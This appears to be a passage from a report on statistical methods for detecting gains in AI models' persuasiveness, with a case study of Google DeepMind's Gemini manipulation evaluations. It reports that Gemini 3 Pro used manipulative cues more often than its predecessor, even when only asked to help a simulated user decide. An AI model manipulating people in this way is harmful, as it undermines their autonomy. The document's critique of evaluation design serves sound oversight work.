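A simple way to adjust for each person's first answer is to subtract it from their last. Regression is better, because it estimates how strongly the first answer predicts the last instead of assuming a one-for-one relationship. If the two answers correlate at 0.8, subtraction lowers the standard deviation from 27 points to about 17, almost as much as regression does. If they correlate at only 0.4, subtraction raises the standard deviation to about 30, while regression still lowers it to about 25.

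Analysts should adjust only for variables recorded before the conversation. If the new model is more persuasive because it keeps people talking longer, for instance, adjusting for conversation length would remove part of the gain the test is meant to measure.

Another method is to compare the models on the same material. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this for automated benchmarks, where two models can answer the same questions. Some questions are hard for both, and taking the difference on each question removes that shared variation. If A and B are the two models' standard errors and r is the correlation between their scores, the standard error of the difference is

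√(A² + B² − 2rAB)

If each model's score has a standard error of 1.4 points, a correlation of 0.5 between the two scores reduces the standard error of their difference from 2.0 points to 1.4.

Testing both models on the same users works well when the users are simulated, because each model can start with the same user holding the same opinion. A real person can have only one first conversation about a topic, but they can discuss one topic with one model and a different topic with the other. Suppose 200 people do this, results have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the two results from the same person correlate at 0.3 because some people are more persuadable than others. The standard error of the difference between models is 20 × √(2 × 0.7/200) = 1.7 points, compared with 2.0 points if 400 people each talk to one model. The first conversation may affect the second, for example by making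 people suspicious, so testers should randomise the order and check whether the new model's gain is similar when they use only first conversations.

Several conversations per person do not help as much if they are all with the same model. Three conversations with each of 200 people give 600 results, but they are not independent. With *m* results per person and a correlation of ρ between them, the effective sample size is the number of results divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. If ρ is 0.3, the 600 results are equivalent to about 375 independent ones. An analyst who treats all 600 as independent will report a standard error that is too small.

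### Variation between topics

The same problem arises with topics. A new model might be better at arguing about nuclear power but no better at arguing about school uniforms. An experiment on those two topics can measure the average gain on them precisely and still provide little evidence about persuasion in general.

If the gain varies between topics with a standard deviation of *t*, and the test uses *k* topics, the standard error for topics in general is

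√(2s²/n + t²/k)

where *n* is the number of people per model. With a *t* of 3 points, 10 topics and 200 people per model, the standard error rises only slightly, from 2.0 to 2.2. But with two topics and 6,300 people per model, it is about 2.2 as well, and the minimum detectable effect is 6 points instead of 1. Recruiting more people would barely help, because nearly all the error comes from having only two topics. With 50 topics, the same 12,600 people could detect a gain of about 1.6 points.

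Ignoring this kind of grouping can make a result look far more certain than it is. Miller found that the correct standard error for a reading test in which several questions share a passage was three times the usual one. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) repeated 36 coding tasks 13 times each for every model. In the worst case, a model's 468 results gave only as much information as about 38 independent ones.

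*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports Messing's finding that standard errors from typical language-model evaluations are 40–60% too small. If a reported standard error is half its true size, two identical models will appear to differ significantly about a third of the time, instead of 5%. The paper recommends checking for such errors by comparing two samples from the same model. Persuasion testers could do this by randomly splitting the people who talked to one model into two groups. Repeating the comparison with different topics in each group would also show how much the choice of topics matters.

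Chen and colleagues' results show how variation between topics can obscure a difference between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect had a standard error of 1.4 percentage points on the minimum wage, but 5.1 points when the researchers pooled both issues and both sides of each. Its pooled effect was 18.7 points, compared with 11.8 points for Grok 4 (standard error 3.0). From these figures alone, the difference could easily be due to chance.

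Both models were less persuasive on the same topics. Claude was ahead by 7.3 points on immigration and 6.0 on the minimum wage, where the standard error of the gap was at most 2.0. The gap was 9.3 points when the models argued for a policy but 3.9 when they argued against it. The right approach is to calculate the gain for each topic and side, then average the gains.

Testers should also check whether one topic is responsible for the result, by repeating the analysis with one topic left out each time. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, the model appeared to make people click more to raise money (p = 0.015), but the effect was no longer significant without the petition on child poverty.

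### Several outcomes and several models

The risk of a false positive grows quickly with the number of comparisons. If a test has four independent outcomes and the models are identical, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%. With 12 comparisons, such as four outcomes in three domains, it is 46%. These probabilities are lower when the outcomes are correlated.

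Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how persuasive each of their 318 human persuaders was. In a one-sided test without correcting for multiple comparisons, three were significantly more persuasive than the AI. But if every persuader had been exactly as good as the AI, about 16 would have passed this test by chance. Singling out the three would have made it look as if a few people could beat the AI.

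The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. This makes false positives rarer but real gains harder to detect. The table shows the effect on the main example.

| Comparisons | p-value needed | Minimum detectable effect, 200 people per model | Chance of detecting a 5.6-point gain | People per model to detect a 3-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
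| 1 | 0.05 | 5.6 points | 80% | 700 |
| 4 | 0.0125 | 6.7 points | 62% | 1,000 |
| 12 | 0.004 | 7.4 points | 47% | 1,200 |
| 78 | 0.0006 | 8.5 points | 27% | 1,600 |

The last row is realistic, since comparing every pair among 13 models takes 78 tests. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) made that many comparisons between AI systems, and its strictest threshold raised the minimum detectable effect from 2.80 standard errors to 4.26. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compared 37 models, and correcting for multiple comparisons raised its minimum detectable effect from 0.28 standard deviations to 0.48. A developer who adds outcomes and old models to a safety test and corrects for all of them is therefore more likely to report no change.

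Other corrections lose less power than Bonferroni. The Holm method applies the Bonferroni threshold only to the smallest p-value, then relaxes it for each subsequent one. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which Akbulut and colleagues used, is more lenient. It limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, rather than the chance of any false positive. For four comparisons, its thresholds are 0.0125 for the smallest p-value, then 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05. The largest p-value below its own threshold counts as significant, and so do all smaller ones. With p-values of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.20, Bonferroni and Holm each find one significant result, while Benjamini–Hochberg finds three. A report has to name its method because the same data could support "one outcome rose" or "three outcomes rose".

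How strictly to correct for multiple comparisons depends on whether a false positive or a missed effect would do more harm. Strict correction makes sense in a drug trial, where a false positive may put a useless treatment on the market. In a safety test, a false positive usually leads to more testing, while a missed gain may lead a developer to release a more persuasive model without extra safeguards.

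Testers can reasonably name two main outcomes in advance, one for opinion and one for behaviour, and correct for multiple comparisons across only those two. The minimum detectable effect for opinion then rises from 5.6 points to 6.2. Testers can report every other outcome with an uncorrected 95% interval and say how many they examined. If one of these other outcomes rises significantly before correction, they should test it again on new participants. The second test makes only one comparison, so it needs no correction. They can use the first result to estimate roughly how many people to recruit, allowing for the chance that it overstates the effect.

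## Showing that persuasiveness has not changed over several generations

An experiment with 200 people per model misses a 3-point gain about two thirds of the time, so a null result does not show that two models are equally persuasive. In an ordinary test, testers assume that the models are equal and look for evidence against this. They can instead run an equivalence test, where they assume that the models differ by a meaningful amount and claim equivalence only if the data rule that out.

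Researchers often skip this step. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) looked at 108 articles in a psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) covers tests of whether shrinking a model damages it, and the researchers committed in advance not to treat a failure to find a difference as equivalence.

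*Making 'null effects' informative* explains that no statistical procedure can confirm that a difference is exactly zero without testing the entire population. Testers can only show that the difference is smaller than some amount that matters, called the equivalence margin.

### The two one-sided tests procedure

The usual method is the two one-sided tests procedure, or TOST, which *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) credits to Schuirmann's work in 1981 and 1987. It comes from drug research, where companies want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. For two models, it has four steps:

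1. Before collecting data, choose the margin, for example 2 points on the 0–100 opinion scale.
2. Run both models in the same experiment and calculate the estimated gain and its standard error.
3. Test the hypothesis that the new model is at least 2 points more persuasive. Reject it if (2 − gain)/SE is at least 1.645.
4. Test the hypothesis that the new model is at least 2 points less persuasive. Reject it if (gain + 2)/SE is at least 1.645.

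If the data reject both hypotheses, the models are equivalent to within 2 points. A quicker way to get the same answer is to check whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −2 and 2. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each test is one-sided with a 5% error rate.

Lakens applies the procedure to a failed replication of a finding that exposure to organic food makes people's moral judgments harsher. The two groups, of 95 and 89 people, averaged 5.25 and 5.22 on a seven-point scale. With a margin of 0.384 points, the two tests gave p-values of 0.001 and 0.004, so the data ruled out an effect as large as the margin.

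In the main example from the previous section, where s is 20 points, 200 people per model give a standard error of 2.0. The 90% interval then extends 3.3 points each way. It can never fit between −2 and 2, even if the two models get identical scores. Passing only becomes possible with about 540 people per model. For an 80% chance of passing when the models really are equal, the number needed is

people per model = 2 × (2.93 × s/margin)²

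or about 1,700. This is a large experiment but a feasible one, since Akbulut and colleagues recruited 10,101 people for their nine studies.

### An upper limit on the gain

A safety test doesn't usually need the fourth step, because a new model that is less persuasive than the last is no cause for alarm. Testers can drop it and calculate only an upper limit on the gain:

upper limit = estimated gain + 1.645 × SE

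If the upper limit is below the margin, the data rule out a gain as large as the margin. Drug researchers call the corresponding design a non-inferiority trial. *Through the looking glass* (Schumi and Wittes, 2011) describes its aim as showing that a new treatment is "not unacceptably worse" than the old one. Here the aim is to show that a new model is not unacceptably more persuasive.

The table shows how the three tests can disagree when the margin is 2 points.

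| People per model | Estimated gain | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 2 points? | Gain of 2 points ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | −3.3 to 3.3 | No | No | No |
| 1,700 | 0.5 | −0.6 to 1.6 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 6,300 | 1.0 | 0.4 to 1.6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1,700 | −1.5 | −2.6 to −0.4 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 1,700 | 2.5 | 1.4 to 3.6 | Yes | No | No |

The first two rows would both appear in a safety report as "no significant difference", but only the second is evidence that little has changed. In the third row, the new model is more persuasive, but by less than the margin.

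For an 80% chance of passing, testing for an upper limit on the increase in persuasiveness takes fewer people than testing for full equivalence, but the number rises steeply if the new model really is slightly better.

| Margin | Equivalence, models equal | Upper limit, models equal | Upper limit, new model 1 point better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,700 per model | 1,200 per model | 4,900 per model |
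| 3 points | 760 | 550 | 1,200 |
| 5 points | 270 | 200 | 310 |

Drug trials usually use a stricter rule based on the end of the 95% interval (1.96 standard errors from the estimate). For a 2-point margin and equally persuasive models, this rule raises the required sample size from about 1,200 to 1,600.

Carelessness in running a study usually makes it harder to show that two models differ, but easier to show that they don't, because it shrinks the measured difference. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of patients switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring a drug non-inferior can rise from 2.5% to 8–10%. Similarly, if a software fault connects 10% of each group to the wrong model, a true gain of 2 points looks like 1.6, and with 1,700 people per model the chance of wrongly ruling out the 2-point gain rises from 5% to about 14%. The gain also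 shrinks to 1.6 points if a fifth of each group ignores the messages.

Testers can reveal such problems by including, as a positive control, a pair of models with a known gap in persuasiveness. They should also calculate the upper limit twice, once for everyone assigned to each model and once for people who had the conversation as planned. European drug regulators require a non-inferiority trial to succeed in both analyses. Schumi and Wittes would run the trial well and rely mainly on the first. That seems right here too, because dropping people can undo the random assignment.

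### Choosing the margin

With 200 people per model and an estimated gain of 0.5 points, the 90% interval runs from −2.8 to 3.8. This result passes an equivalence test with a margin of 4 points but not one with a margin of 2. A developer who picks the margin after seeing the data can always choose one wide enough to claim equivalence, so testers should preregister it.

Other fields have several ways of choosing a margin, and some suit persuasion better than others. Pain researchers base theirs on the smallest change patients notice. *Making 'null effects' informative* reports that people with back pain begin to say they feel slightly better after a change of 9 mm on a 100 mm scale. A margin chosen this way could be too large for persuasion, because people may not notice a 2-point shift in their opinion, but it could still matter if the model talks to millions of voters.

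When researchers have only their resources to guide the choice of margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest one that the study has enough power to test. With 200 people per model, that would be 5.9 points, so a model that moves opinion by 15 points could count as equivalent to one that moves it by 10. Lakens acknowledges that this kind of margin reflects what researchers can afford, and that a very wide one shows how little the data can rule out. Such a margin is a poor basis for a safety claim because a smaller study gets a wider one.

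Known differences between models are a better guide for choosing the equivalence margin. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of 5 percentage points to test whether eight similar models were equivalent, because that group differed from another tier of models by 30 to 48 points. Gaps in persuasiveness are much smaller. The two versions of GPT-4o in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* differed by 3.5 points, so they would have counted as equivalent under a 5-point margin.

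Drug regulators base the margin on the size of the existing drug's effect. Schumi and Wittes describe a method from the US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance, which the agency finalised in *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016). The method starts with a cautious estimate of how much better the existing drug is than a placebo, usually the lower end of the 95% interval. The margin is then the largest share of that benefit that doctors would accept losing. For persuasion, if the old model beats a neutral chat by 10 points, with an interval from 8 to 12, the starting figure is 8. A 2-point margin would allow the new model to be more persuasive than the old one by a quarter of that figure.

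For a developer with an alert threshold, the best starting point for setting a margin is probably the gap between that threshold and the critical capability level. Suppose the alert threshold is an effect of 15 points, the critical level is 20, and the developer releases four models between full assessments. The four together must not gain more than 5 points, so an equal split gives each release a margin of 1.25 points, or less if the developer is unsure where the critical level lies.

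Whichever method testers use, the margin should be in points rather than standard deviations. A margin of 0.1 standard deviations is 2 points when the standard deviation is 20 but 2.7 when it is 27, so a noisier measure would get a wider margin. Testers can also report results for stricter and looser margins alongside the main one. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale and also gave results for 5 and 7.

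The margin sets how much extra persuasive power is acceptable. *baymedr*, an article on statistical software, notes that choosing it is not a statistical question and recommends leaving the choice to experts in the field or following regulators' guidance. European drug regulators have discussed surveying experts, according to *The ABC of non-inferiority margin setting*. The developer should not choose the margin alone because it benefits from a wide one, which makes the test cheaper and easier to pass. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* raises the same concern about drug trials, where researchers may set wide margins to avoid the cost of a very large study. A government institute or regulator could consult developers and people who study elections and fraud, then publish a margin for everyone.

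The safety chapter of the European Union's voluntary code, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), has a rule of this kind but gives no number. It lets a developer skip independent external evaluation of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Among other conditions, the new model's benchmark scores must be no higher than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The code also requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error, which implies that the noisier the test, the lower the new model has to score. An upper limit has this property, so it is a better reading of the rule than accepting any non-significant increase, which would make a smaller test easier to pass.

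### How four null results can hide a 6-point gain

Suppose a developer releases five models, A to E, each 1.5 points more persuasive than the one before. It compares each new model with its predecessor and recruits 200 new people per model each time, which gives every comparison a standard error of 2.0 points. Each comparison then has about a 12% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The chance that all four find nothing is 0.88⁴, or about 60%.

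By then, E is 6 points more persuasive than A. If A moved opinion by 10 points, E moves it by 16, yet the developer may have published four reports of no significant change. Comparing E directly with A, with the same standard error of 2.0, would detect the gain about 85% of the time and require only 400 people, compared with 1,600 for the four separate studies.

Adding up the four estimated gains does not help much, because their errors accumulate too. The standard error of the total is √(4 × 2²) = 4 points, so a true gain of 6 points would be significant only about 32% of the time.

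Equivalence tests between consecutive models don't solve the problem either. If each model gains 1.5 points over the last, four very large studies with a 2-point margin could correctly find each consecutive pair equivalent, even though the total gain is 6 points. Drug researchers call this problem biocreep, although in their case the gradual change is a loss of effectiveness. Schumi and Wittes describe drug B passing a comparison with drug A, then drug C passing a comparison with drug B, and so on until the newest drug may be no better than a placebo.

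Google DeepMind's safety assessments include a chain of comparisons between successive models. The *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) concludes that the model is unlikely to reach any critical capability level because it shows no material increase in relevant performance over Gemini 3.1 Pro. The company had already described Gemini 3.1 Pro's highest odds ratio for manipulation as the same as Gemini 3 Pro's. It also compared both Pro models with a non-AI baseline, so a large cumulative gain would be harder to miss.

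The European code partly blocks such chains. A reference model must either have gone through the full risk assessment itself or have been on the market before the code was published in July 2025. A model that skipped the full assessment because it resembled a reference model therefore cannot become the next reference. But a developer can still switch to a newer, more persuasive reference after each full assessment, and models that were on the market before publication qualify without any assessment under the code.

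### How much one null result should change your mind

Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a new model is 1.5 points more persuasive than the last and that it is no more persuasive at all. With a standard error of 2.0, a null result occurs 88% of the time if there is a gain and 95% of the time if there isn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a gain after a null result is

0.88/(0.88 + 0.95) = 48%

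One null result between successive generations lowers the probability that the newer model gained 1.5 points, rather than nothing, by only two percentage points. Four in a row lower the probability that every generation gained 1.5 points, rather than none gaining anything, only to about 43%. A single null result from comparing E directly with A would lower it to about 14%.

Passing an equivalence test is much stronger evidence. With 1,700 people per model and a 2-point margin, a new model passes 80% of the time if there is no gain and 5% of the time if the gain is 2 points. If those two cases were equally likely beforehand, a pass lowers the probability of a gain from 50% to about 6%.

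These calculations use only whether the result was significant, and the estimate contains more information. If the estimated gain is 3 points with a standard error of 2.0, the result is not significant, but an estimate of 3 is 2.3 times as likely with a true gain of 1.5 points as with no gain. The probability of a gain therefore rises from 50% to 70%. Reporting only "no significant difference" could hide evidence that the new model is more persuasive. The baymedr software calculates this kind of ratio, called a Bayes factor, for equivalence and non-inferiority designs.

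### Keeping a reference model and fitting a trend

The simplest remedy is to keep one old model as a fixed reference and include it in every study. As the gap between new models and the reference grows, it becomes easier to detect. In the example, the chance of finding a significant difference from A is 12% for B, 32% for C, 61% for D and 85% for E.

Testers can do better by pooling the studies and fitting a straight line to the gains over A. The table compares the options when every generation gains 1.5 points.

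| Design | Total people | Chance of detecting the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Each model against its predecessor, tested separately | 1,600 | 12% each time |
| The same four studies, with the estimated gains added up | 1,600 | 32% |
| E against A in one study | 400 | 85% |
| All five models in one study, with a fitted trend | 1,000 | 92% |
| Each new model against A in four studies, with a fitted trend | 1,600 | 98% |

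The first and last designs use the same number of people, and their experiments differ only in that model A replaces the predecessor. A straight line assumes steady progress. If all the gain came from one model, the line would spread it across several generations, so testers should also plot each model's estimate. When the budget allows, testers can include the new model, its predecessor and the reference in one study to measure both the latest change and the total change.

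The reference should be a model whose risks have been properly assessed and found acceptable. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* warns that showing two new, poorly studied treatments to be equivalent adds little knowledge, and the same applies to two poorly studied models. Medical researchers also refer back to the original placebo comparison. *A victim of its own progress* recommends basing the margin for a new migraine drug at least partly on placebo-controlled trials of the drug it is compared with. For persuasion, this means including a neutral chat as the placebo and limiting the total gain since the reference model, as well as the gain from each generation to the next.

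### Retired models and changing participants

Developers should store the reference model together with the prompts and settings from the original test. Outside testers, who may lose access to a company's model, can choose a reference model with openly available weights and store a copy.

If testers have to replace the reference model, they should first test the old and new models in the same study, while the old one is still available. Suppose they compare the old reference, A, with its replacement, C, using 800 people per model, which gives a standard error of 1.0 points. They can then estimate a later model's gain over A by adding its gain over C to C's gain over A. If the later comparison has a standard error of 2.0 points, the combined estimate has a standard error of √(2.0² + 1.0²) = 2.2 points, which is only slightly less precise.

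Participants change too. People may become warier of chatbots, or more of the volunteers on the recruitment site may have already taken part in several persuasion studies. *The ABC of non-inferiority margin setting* describes a similar problem in medicine, where a drug's advantage over a placebo can be smaller today than it was in the original trial.

Suppose an older reference model moved opinion by 12 points in March, and by November every model's effect is a quarter smaller. A new model that would have moved the March participants by 15 points now moves people by 11.3, so it seems slightly less persuasive than the reference model. Rerunning the reference model in November would give 9 points, showing that the new model is 2.3 points more persuasive. The gap would have been 3 points in March, so a margin set in points becomes easier to meet as people become harder to persuade. Testers should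 therefore also report the ratio of the two effects, which is 1.25 in both months. If the reference model's effect relative to a neutral chat has changed between tests, people's susceptibility to persuasion may have changed.

### Reporting a null result

"The new model shows no significant uplift in persuasiveness over earlier models" is a bad way to report a null result. It leaves out how large a gain the test could have missed and whether anyone compared the model with more than its immediate predecessor.

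A good sentence for reporting a study with 200 people per model would be: "The new model moved opinion 0.5 points more than its predecessor (95% interval −3.4 to 4.4), so we cannot rule out a gain as large as our preregistered margin of 2 points."

If each model were tested on 1,700 people, the report could read: "The new model moved opinion 0.5 points more than its predecessor and 1.2 points more than the 2024 reference model. The upper limits on these differences are 1.6 and 2.3 points, so we can rule out a 2-point gain since the last release but not since 2024."

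Medical researchers have a standard checklist for equivalence and non-inferiority trials, published in 2012, which YHEC's *Clinical Equivalence and Non Inferiority Report* (2021) reproduces. Persuasion testers have no such standard, but a report of a null result should give at least these figures:

- The number of people assigned to each model and to the control group, and how many finished.
- Each model's effect compared with the control group, with the standard deviation of the outcome.
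- The estimated gain over the previous model, with its standard error and 95% interval.
- The estimated gain over a fixed reference model, with the same details.
- The minimum detectable effect for each of these comparisons.
- The equivalence margins for one step and for the total gain, with who chose them, when and why.
- The upper limit on each gain, or the 90% interval if the report claims equivalence.
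- The number of people who did and did not act in each group, for outcomes such as donations.
- The share of conversations in which each model refused or argued the other side.
- The number of topics, outcomes and models compared, with any correction for multiple comparisons.

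## A worked case: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and their successors

In November 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro showed no significant improvement over earlier models at manipulating people. From the published details of the experiment, an outsider can estimate that it could have missed an improvement as large as 4 to 7 points on a 100-point opinion scale, depending on how one reads an ambiguous caption.

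### The experiment

Google DeepMind recruited 610 people in the UK through Prolific. Some talked with a chatbot that was instructed to win them over to a particular position and given a set of manipulative techniques it could use. The others read flashcards with common arguments for or against a position. Participants rated the strength and direction of their opinion before and after. The researchers also measured whether participants were willing to donate to a relevant cause or sign a petition. They used odds ratios to compare the chatbot with the flashcards.

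Both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than the cards on most measures, and the difference between them was not significant. Google DeepMind said the results "did not near alert thresholds". It presented them in a chart and gave no odds ratios or confidence intervals in the text. The summary table refers to "prior models", but Gemini 2.5 Pro is the only earlier model in the detailed results.

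Google DeepMind also counted manipulative cues in the transcripts of the human experiment and in conversations with simulated users. Gemini 3 Pro used them more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when its only instruction was to help a simulated user reach a decision. Better compliance with instructions to manipulate therefore cannot fully explain the increase.

The company saw no evidence that the extra cues made the model more effective. This null result also depends on the same 610 people, but Akbulut and colleagues' much larger study gives it some support, since the frequency of cues there did not consistently predict changes of mind. The increase in cues is missing from the summary table and from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), which repeats the table. Someone who read only the card could easily conclude that nothing about manipulation had changed.

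Outside testers sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as radicalisation and threats to democracy and found a low rate of overtly harmful responses. This is evidence about what the model will write, but not about whether it would persuade anyone.

### How many people talked to each model

According to the chart's caption, the results compare 421 people in the adversarial condition with 189 in the control condition "for each model". Since 421 and 189 add up to 610, the 421 may be the total for both chatbots, which would mean about 210 people per model. But "for each model" suggests that 421 people talked to each one.

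About 210 people per model seems more likely, because random assignment to three equal groups might well produce groups of roughly 210, 210 and 189. If Google DeepMind had run a separate study for each model, both studies would have had to end up with exactly 421 and 189 people, unless the caption gives the numbers for only one of them. The numbers could match if the researchers set quotas.

The table shows what each possibility implies for a comparison between the two models. The figures are calculated with the formulas from the earlier sections, assuming a standard deviation of 20 points, and are not Google DeepMind's. The 3.5-point gain is the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*.

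| Design | Standard error | Minimum detectable effect | Chance of detecting a 3.5-point gain | Smallest gain it could probably rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 210 people per model, one study | 1.9 points | 5.5 points | 43% | 4.8 points |
| 421 people per model, one study | 1.4 points | 3.9 points | 72% | 3.4 points |
| 421 people per model, separate studies with 189 card readers each | 2.5 points | 6.9 points | 29% | 6.2 points |

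The last column gives the smallest equivalence margin for which the test would have an 80% chance of ruling out a gain that large if the models were equal. Doubling the number of people per model doesn't help if the models were tested in separate studies, because each study adds error from its own small group of card readers.

The true minimum detectable effects could be larger, because Google DeepMind tested several versions of Gemini 3 Pro. If 421 people were split between three models instead of two, the minimum detectable effect would be about 6.7 points.

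The report's section on manipulation does not give a standard deviation, but the contest between AI and expert persuaders implies a value between about 17 and 25 points. The minimum detectable effect is then between 4.6 and 6.8 points with 210 people per model, and between 3.3 and 4.8 points with 421 per model in a single study.

Calculations in points are also somewhat generous to the test, because Google DeepMind reported odds ratios, which require a yes-or-no outcome. In Akbulut and colleagues' policy experiments, 40% of people signed the petition after talking to Gemini 3 Pro with instructions to manipulate, and 15% donated. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had achieved those rates here, its successor would have needed to raise them by this much for the test to detect the improvement reliably:

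| Outcome | Older model | Newer model, 210 people each | Newer model, 421 people each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | 40% | 53% | 49% |
| Donated | 15% | 25% | 22% |

Even with 421 people per model in the same study, the test could easily have missed a one-third increase in the number of donors.

### What the null result supports

The experiment is good evidence that both models can influence people more than a set of cards can, at least among British volunteers on Prolific. It is also fairly good evidence against a very large improvement from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro. If Gemini 3 Pro had moved opinion 8 points further, the test would have had at least a 90% chance of detecting the difference under any of the three designs in the first table.

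The null result is weak evidence against a smaller improvement. Suppose someone initially thought that a 3.5-point gain and no gain were equally likely. With 210 people per model, the null result should lower their probability of a gain from 50% to about 37%. With 421 people per model in one study, it should lower it to about 23%.

The report's section on manipulation leaves out several things a reader would need to say more:

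- The equivalence margin, or any other statement of how large a gain would matter.
- The power of the comparison, or its minimum detectable effect.
- The alert threshold as a number.
- How the researchers turned changes on the opinion scale into odds ratios. If they counted flipped opinions only among people who began on the other side, as Akbulut and colleagues did, the comparison used fewer people than the table assumes.
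- The number of topics, the drop-out rate and how often each model refused.
- Whether participants talked to both models during the same period.

Some of these problems could each be fixed with one sentence. For example, Google DeepMind could have reported the odds ratio between the two models with its 95% interval, which would show how large a gain is consistent with the data.

### Google DeepMind's reason for releasing the model

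Google DeepMind's risk assessment is mainly meant to determine whether a model has reached a critical capability level, so the company did not need to show that the two models were equally persuasive. A model can improve considerably and still be well below such a level. If the alert threshold were an effect of 20 points, for example, the difference between an effect of 8 points and one of 11 for Gemini 3 Pro would matter little for the release decision.

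The company also describes this critical level and its assessment of the risk as exploratory, and expects that both may change. It includes a safety margin for uncertainty when it decides whether a model may have reached a critical level. If it can't rule this out, it adds safeguards. It initially did this with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, before further analysis showed that the model was below the critical level.

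I think this is a reasonable basis for a release decision, but it makes the missing threshold more important than the null result. The report's argument is much clearer in the cybersecurity section. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, which put it above the alert threshold. The Gemini 2.5 models solved 6. But Gemini 3 Pro solved none of a more realistic set of 13 challenges from start to finish, so Google DeepMind judged it to be below the critical level. The report gives readers the evidence they need to dispute that judgement, but for manipulation they have to take the company's word that the results were not near the threshold.

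Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, published in February 2026, makes it possible to check this a little further. It reports that Gemini 3 Pro's highest odds ratio compared with the non-AI baseline was 3.6. If the baseline cards changed 31% of people's minds, as they did among opponents in Akbulut and colleagues' policy experiments, that ratio means the model changed about 62%.

With 189 people reading cards and 210 talking to the model, the 95% interval for that odds ratio would run from about 2.4 to 5.5, and the one-sided upper limit would be about 5.1. If Google DeepMind's alert threshold were an odds ratio of 8, the experiment would comfortably support the claim that the model was below it. If the threshold were 4, the estimate would be below it, but the data could not rule out that the model had crossed it.

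Even a published threshold would be hard to interpret without the cards, because weak cards raise the odds ratio, as they did in Akbulut and colleagues' finance experiments. A developer could bring an odds ratio below a fixed threshold by writing better cards, without changing the model.

### Gemini 3.1 Pro has the same highest odds ratio

Google DeepMind ran a full evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro, focusing on Deep Think, a mode that uses more computing power on hard problems. It reported that the model was better than the non-AI baseline at changing beliefs, with a maximum odds ratio of 3.6, "the same as Gemini 3 Pro", but did not reach the alert threshold.

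Two models can have the same maximum and still differ a lot. Suppose a test has three measures of belief change:

| Measure | Older model's odds ratio | Newer model's odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| B | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| C | 1.2 | 2.4 |

The newer model is clearly more persuasive, but reporting only the maximum would show no change. The maximum also tends to be too high, for the same reason that the best score from several prompts does.

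The match could also be a coincidence. The model card does not give the number of participants, but suppose Google DeepMind ran a new study with 189 card readers and 210 people talking to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and compared it with a Gemini 3 Pro study of the same size. If both studies found an odds ratio of 3.6, the 95% interval for the ratio of the two odds ratios would be about 0.56 to 1.80. So if Gemini 3 Pro changed the minds of 62% of people, Gemini 3.1 Pro's true figure could be from about 47% to 74%.

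The card does not mention donations or petitions, although the Gemini 3 Pro test included both. This gap is important because the UK AI Security Institute's petition study found that effects on opinion and action don't necessarily go together.

It is also unclear whether Deep Think is the most persuasive way to run the model. More reasoning can help a model plan an argument, but it also made Gemini 3 Pro less likely to argue for harmful positions in the test by Kowal and colleagues. This effect may not appear on ordinary policy questions, but Google DeepMind could check by testing both modes. It did so for cybersecurity, where Deep Think performed considerably worse than the standard mode after accounting for computing costs. For Gemini 3 Pro, it reported only that the safety results with Deep Think were consistent with the original ones.

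The blogger thezvi wrote in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that a brief summary was much better than nothing but "rather unacceptable" for a frontier model. The summary covers manipulation in a single sentence, which contains more numerical information than the text of the longer Gemini 3 Pro report but not enough to show whether the new model had improved.

### The Flash models rely on earlier results

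Google DeepMind does not run a full safety evaluation on every model. After the first release of a new frontier model, it reassesses later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. It has therefore used another model's results for several of its smaller, cheaper Flash models.

| Model | Published | Basis for the conclusion about critical capability levels |
|---|---|---|
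| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro's results |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro's results |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash's results |

None of these three model cards contains a manipulation result. Their statements that the models are unlikely to reach any critical level add no new data on persuasion, so they don't count as three more null results.

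Relying on Gemini 3.1 Pro became harder to justify over time. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) explains that the company evaluated Gemini 3.1 Pro because it was the most generally capable model when the card was published. But Gemini 3.6 Flash beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on every benchmark in the same card. It scored 49% to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 12% on a test of long software tasks, and 1421 to 965 on a test of knowledge work.

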